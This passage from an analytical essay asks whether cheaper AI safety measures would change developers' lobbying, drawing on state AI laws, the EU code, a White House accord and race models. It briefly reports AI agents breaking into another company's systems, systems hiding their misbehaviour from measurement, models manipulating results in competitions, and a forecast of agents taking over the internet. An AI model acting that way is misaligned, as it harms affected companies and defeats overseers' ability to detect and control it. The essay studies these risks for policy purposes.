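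Illinois brought the audits back in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Much of the technology industry lobbied against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed independent audits among the essential elements of a good state law.

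In Illinois, OpenAI seems to have accepted a cost it had rejected in 2024, but the Illinois audit is milder than the one in SB 1047. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept to its own published plan, so the developer largely decides what the auditor looks for. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with the whole bill, including its requirement of "reasonable care" to avoid harm. Amodei worried in 2024 that this could turn into a vague and intrusive test.

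### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the law binds companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

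Meta's executives had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction either, so Meta's refusal to sign the code could reflect what they believed about the danger. But Amazon had no known signatories in 2023, and it signed the code. Another possible explanation is cost. Meta had published many of its models for anyone to download, and a company can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people are running on their own computers. The code's safety duties could therefore have cost Meta much more than OpenAI. Or Meta may have disliked the copyright chapter.

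### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which would have spared developers the cost of complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

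Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he announced a policy of creating a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

OpenAI's approach to state laws has changed more than its preference for a national law. In a post published with its August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane was praising "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. Matching laws are cheaper to obey than conflicting ones, so both positions would save the company money. Lehane still wanted to keep states out of national security and highly technical testing.

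Anthropic's position is harder to explain by the cost of compliance. It also prefers federal rules, but it opposed a ban that would have freed it from state duties at no cost. It may have expected to gain from laws that held its competitors to practices it already followed. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company might argue this because it feared a catastrophe or because it feared losing customers to less careful rivals.

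### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up internal safety controls and to have an independent auditor assess them and a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

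On 3 December the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

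The accord reverses the test that the California bills provide, because it cost all of these companies little while their views of the danger differed widely. Huang, the leader most dismissive of the danger, signed alongside Amodei. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from a company's signature about what its leaders believe.

Meta's behaviour is the clearest sign that the cost and force of a rule matter. It fought SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, and refused to sign the European code. Yet *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord after suggesting it to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Thirteen days before the signing, Zuckerberg had rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, so he hadn't come to share his competitors' view. He may have hoped that a voluntary promise would prevent a law, as the carmakers did when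 they offered the crankcase valve. The accord leaves that possibility open, since it says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, even though the commitment was almost free.

| Measure | Main duties | Largest fine | In favour | Opposed or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | 10% of training computing cost; 30% for repeats | Anthropic (cautiously); Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
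| SB 53, California (2025) | Published safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million | Anthropic; OpenAI by 2026 | OpenAI in 2025 |
| EU code (2025) | Commitments on safety, transparency and copyright | None for refusing to sign | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon; xAI in part | Meta |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | OpenAI, Anthropic | Industry pressure to weaken it |
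| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Published safety plan, yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | OpenAI | Technology lobby, without OpenAI or Anthropic |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Microsoft and Amazon did not sign |

The table broadly fits the idea that companies oppose costly rules and accept cheap ones, but six measures and a handful of companies are too few to establish it. The rules differ in more than cost. SB 1047 was the most expensive, but it was also the first, the most open to lawsuits and the only one that restricted which models a company could release. The later measures came when AI was more powerful and the public was more worried, which could have made companies more cooperative whatever the rules cost.

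### Asking for a tougher law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into another company's systems, and to set stronger security requirements throughout development.

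In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for compulsory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

These are the clearest cases of a developer supporting a rule that would be costly to obey. Monitoring is expensive, but OpenAI was already paying for it after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A law requiring monitoring would cost OpenAI little extra, while a competitor without a monitoring system would have to build one. In the terms used for DuPont, such a law raises rivals' costs. OpenAI's support grew even though safety had become more expensive for it, because lobbyists care about the cost that the law adds.

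Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers. If much of the cost is fixed, it would take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. For example, if every company needed a compliance team costing $10 million a year, the team would cost 0.04% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $24 billion and 1.7% for one with $600 million. OpenAI's Lehane had made a similar argument in 2025, when he asked Newsom to exempt small developers because larger ones were better able to bear the cost.

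The rules may protect OpenAI from competition less than Kimura suggests. SB 53's strictest duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wants national rules to cover only a handful of rich laboratories. OpenAI's most serious competitors, such as Google and Anthropic, can easily afford a compliance team. The burden would be heaviest for the fairly small group of developers just large enough to be covered.

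OpenAI's public warnings also grew stronger over the same few weeks. The company may have changed its position on SB 53 because it was alarmed, because it had already spent the money on monitoring, or because it wanted to look responsible after an embarrassing accident. All three motives followed from the same break-in, so timing doesn't distinguish them. A better test would be OpenAI's position on a law requiring something the company says is necessary but doesn't yet do.

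### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending shows which laws people in the industry were willing to pay to support or oppose. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Meta set up its own groups to back candidates for state office. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

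Anthropic's gift was twenty times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53. It seems unlikely that the company expected to recover that much from disclosure rules alone, so it presumably cared about stricter laws still to come. The gift is better evidence of commitment than an endorsement, which costs nothing, but we can't tell from it whether the company wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to constrain competitors.

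The donations also show that a company's official position can be incomplete. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had helped write and sponsor the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI expressed support for the act a month later, while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to the campaign against Bores. Brockman's donations came from his own money rather than the company's.

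## Whether cheaper safety would work on AI developers as it did on polluters

When polluters changed position, other things had usually changed too, not just the cost of the remedy. Depending on the case, scientists had measured the harm, engineers had shown that a remedy worked, someone stood to profit from selling it, some firms could adopt it more cheaply than others, or a law was about to apply to all of them. If these conditions don't hold for AI, making safety cheaper may do little to change what developers say or lobby for.

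### A harm that scientists could measure

DuPont decided to stop making CFCs within days of seeing new measurements of ozone loss. AI leaders have also reacted to concrete evidence, as Altman did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

But the measured ozone loss was a small amount of the harm people feared, whereas predicting extinction from a break-in that hurt nobody requires extrapolation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that equally badly behaved but more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zuckerberg and Huang can accept every fact about the break-in and still reject that forecast.

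*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says it could be hard to tell whether safety is improving, partly because AI systems may try to hide their misbehaviour. Better measurement may not solve this problem. The comparison with ozone therefore works fairly well for hacking, where investigators can count intrusions, but badly for loss of control. Missing measurements matter less for AI than they did for CFCs, though, because several AI leaders acknowledged a risk of extinction without them.

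### A remedy that engineers could test

A power company could measure how much sulphur went into a scrubber and how much came out. Developers can test a weapons filter in much the same way, by counting the dangerous requests that get past it. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, so they can check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic has committed to this whether or not its rivals do.

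AI may get harder to make safe as it becomes more capable, whereas sulphur doesn't get harder to remove as power stations improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of some resource, such as training data or computing, that a given method needs to bring a model of a given capability to a fixed safety target. If a model ten times as large needs five times as much safety training, the burden has halved relative to the model's size. If it needs twenty times as much, the relative burden has doubled. Better methods can change these figures, but safety that becomes cheaper for this year's models may not stay cheap for next year's.

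### A supplier with something to sell

DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, and Engelhard lobbied for strict car emission limits while selling catalytic converters. Some companies can profit from AI safety too. Illinois's audit law and the White House accord both create work for auditors, and other firms sell monitoring tools. A developer whose models are unusually reliable can also charge more for them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that how AI companies make money could increase or reduce their customers' demand for safety.

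Still, no AI company is in DuPont's position. Few competitors could make CFC substitutes, but an alignment method is mostly knowledge, so rivals can copy it once it is published, and safety researchers usually want them to copy it. An outside supplier of safety tools has only a few large customers and, like the makers of catalytic converters, may hesitate to annoy them. Customers pay for reliability, which leaves little market for work on preventing human extinction.

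### Firms with unequal costs

Costs differ among developers. OpenAI already pays to monitor its models, while a company that lets people download its models can't monitor them afterwards. Developers also differ in what they would lose from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slower development. A company in the lead might hope a slowdown would preserve its position.

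Publishing a cheap safety method would shrink these differences. In the example of the two refrigerant makers, a firm gained from a rule only if the rule cost its rival more than twice as much. Suppose a monitoring rule costs OpenAI $100 million and a competitor $500 million, and a new method cuts both costs to $10 million. The competitor then has less reason to fight the rule, but OpenAI loses the kind of commercial reason to support it that DuPont had.

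### A rule that binds rivals

AI leaders say they want their rivals to be bound too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) to introduce a model of two competing firms. When the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When the danger is high, each prefers to stop only if the other does too.

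A rule about safety measures may not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A speed limit chosen to maximise the developers' own combined payoff would extend the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

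Gan also tries making every developer devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, without slowing down. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, partly because developers learn about safety only about 60% faster with five times as much computing. The White House accord does not slow the race in this model because companies still gain as much from going faster. The percentages depend on a made-up scenario, but the comparison suggests that cheap safety can't replace a limit on speed if safety research mainly needs time.

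The rule also has to cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In that model, a weak safety standard for only the second company can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI has no such treaty, and Amodei says it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian countries were complying with one. AI lacks this condition more clearly than any of the other four, and making safety cheaper would not create it.

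### Declaring the problem solved

A developer with a cheap safety measure may start to say that the danger is under control. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He says the risks can never be zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and says that Amodei has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

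A company that sounds less worried after adopting a good safety measure isn't necessarily in denial, because the measure does reduce the danger. How much its estimate of the risk falls is better evidence. If a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and adopts a filter that removes a twentieth of the danger, its estimate should fall to 9.5%. If it begins calling the risk negligible, the filter can't explain the change.

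A developer may also admit only the dangers that it can fix cheaply, as carmakers did with crankcase fumes. Meta's safety framework, which leaves out loss of control, may be an example. Fixing misuse needn't reduce the danger of loss of control. *The Missing Half* (2026) found that teaching models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably make less common the harmful behaviour that emerges during training, such as manipulating results when competing with other models. But judging by Anthropic's warnings in 2026, a cheap remedy for misuse doesn't always distract a company from loss of control.

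Success at alignment could even make misuse worse, because an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this.

### Spending the saving on speed

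A developer that spends less on safety can use the savings to build more capable AI. Suppose a company needs 20% more computing to monitor all its research, and a new method cuts this to 1%. With the same total computing, the company now has about 19% more for the research itself. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing for research only doubles its pace, so this company's research would move about 9% faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on how many firms are competing.

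Cheaper safety could change what companies dare to do more than what they believe about the risks. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because an activity has become safer. For example, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it if there had been a cheap way to fix the model.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show how better safety can make a race more dangerous overall. In their model, two rival states compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in the example below it has a 25% chance of rising by one level each round. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the technology safely and wins.

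Before then, each state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which carries a 5% risk of disaster. The weaker version fails harmlessly half the time, and the stronger one 5% of the time. If both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first. Each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, −0.3 for losing the race and 0 for winning, so both would rather lose than cause a disaster.

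One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version available to each becomes safer. When there are several outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing its own plan, the table shows the safest.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
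| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17.1% |
| 10% | The same | 10.7% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

When the risk of each deployment is 22%, both states are too afraid of a disaster to use their most powerful version. At 19%, they would use it if they were level, so the leader tries to win with the weaker version before the laggard catches up. At 16%, even the laggard is willing to gamble. Reducing the risk of each deployment by about a quarter has made a disaster more than four times as likely. Once both states are taking the greatest risk they can, further safety improvements reduce the danger, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%.

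The example makes only the most powerful version safer and assumes that both states know the risks exactly. It also has only three levels of knowledge, so behaviour changes abruptly. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The group considers an increase in danger very unlikely in practice. It adds that companies already working at the limit of what they can build cannot take more risk, so better safety always helps there. Cheap safety is therefore most likely to backfire with developers that are holding back from that limit.

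The effect of better safety also depends on which kind of safety improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race or slow down so that safety research can keep up. A disaster can happen only while AI is ahead of safety. In a simple version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant during that period, and a firm's profit rises twice as fast with its own progress as it falls with its rival's.

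Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for the firms to race whatever happens. A safeguard that cuts the rate from 0.6 to 0.4 would end any agreement to slow down. If researchers instead raise the speed of safety research to three quarters of AI's top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the firms can sustain a slowdown even at 0.4. A cheap fix for today's models could thus encourage racing, while research that helps safety keep pace with new models would discourage it.

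There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If executives behave similarly, a developer that is losing is the most likely to spend its savings on speed. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may also wait and learn from its rivals' experience.

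### Why cheap measures may still help

Developers can adopt a cheap measure without agreeing about the danger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple and reduces performance only slightly. Its technique adds artificial text to a developer's existing training data, so it needs no new algorithm.

Competition for staff can then spread a practice. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in it soon afterwards. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz worries that some recruits name a practice only to show that they fit in. Pressure from recruits also seems more likely to spread a cheap measure than a two-month delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),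 several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long run.

Lower costs also make a safety measure easier to require by law. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic had focused on modest proposals, such as transparency laws, because they "have felt like all that was possible". A cheap measure shown to work would give legislators a more ambitious option.

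A safety measure can become a legal duty without a new law if it gets cheap enough. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and a court can judge whether they took it partly by what a precaution would have cost. The invented company spends $12 billion a year on computing for its customers, and a filter might prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. If the filter used 23.7% of that computing, it would cost $2.8 billion a year and the company could reasonably refuse it, but at 1% it would cost $120 million and refusing it would look careless.

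Finally, a developer can't keep saying that a safety measure is unaffordable once a competitor has published a low price for it. It may find another objection, as utilities and carmakers often did. But critics can then debate whether the measure works or who should regulate it, rather than a cost that only the company knows.

### What to expect if a safety measure becomes cheap

If the earlier cases are a good guide, a fall in the cost of safety should change how AI developers lobby more than what they say about catastrophe. The predictions below assume that the fall is large and public, and that no major accident, change of leadership or new law comes at the same time.

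| What becomes cheap | Who should move, and how | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring models that use tools, from 20% to 1% of computing | Meta stops opposing rules that require it; its view of loss of control stays the same | Meta keeps fighting such rules, or its leaders begin to warn of loss of control |
| Safeguards that users can't remove from downloaded models | Meta accepts safety duties like those in the European code and says more about misuse | Meta still refuses and says as little as before |
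| Testing before release, from weeks to days | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support compulsory testing and release models sooner | They oppose it, or use the time saved for more tests |
| A proven way to keep advanced AI under control | OpenAI and Anthropic say the danger has fallen and stop asking for a slowdown | They keep asking for one |

The first prediction is the most useful test because Meta has resisted costly rules and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has expressed less worry than his rivals. If he began to warn of losing control of AI soon after monitoring became cheap, that would be better evidence that cost affects belief than anything in the history of CFCs or smog. It still wouldn't be conclusive without internal documents, since he could already have held the view privately.

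The prediction about downloadable models is less certain, because Meta may have refused the European code over copyright rather than safety. The last prediction assumes that developers mean what they say. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept calling for a slowdown after someone had solved the problem they cited, people who suspect them of wanting to hold back competitors would have a stronger case.

Nvidia will probably react little to any of these changes, because it doesn't pay for most safety measures. Monitoring that uses a lot of computing even helps it sell chips. If Huang became more willing to discuss catastrophe when safety got cheaper for his customers, Nvidia's own costs would be a poor explanation.

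Researchers could begin with Anthropic's weapons filters, which have already become cheaper. Anthropic published the lower cost in 2026. If cost affects lobbying, developers without such filters should then have become more willing to accept a law requiring them, and developers that already had them should have changed their positions less.
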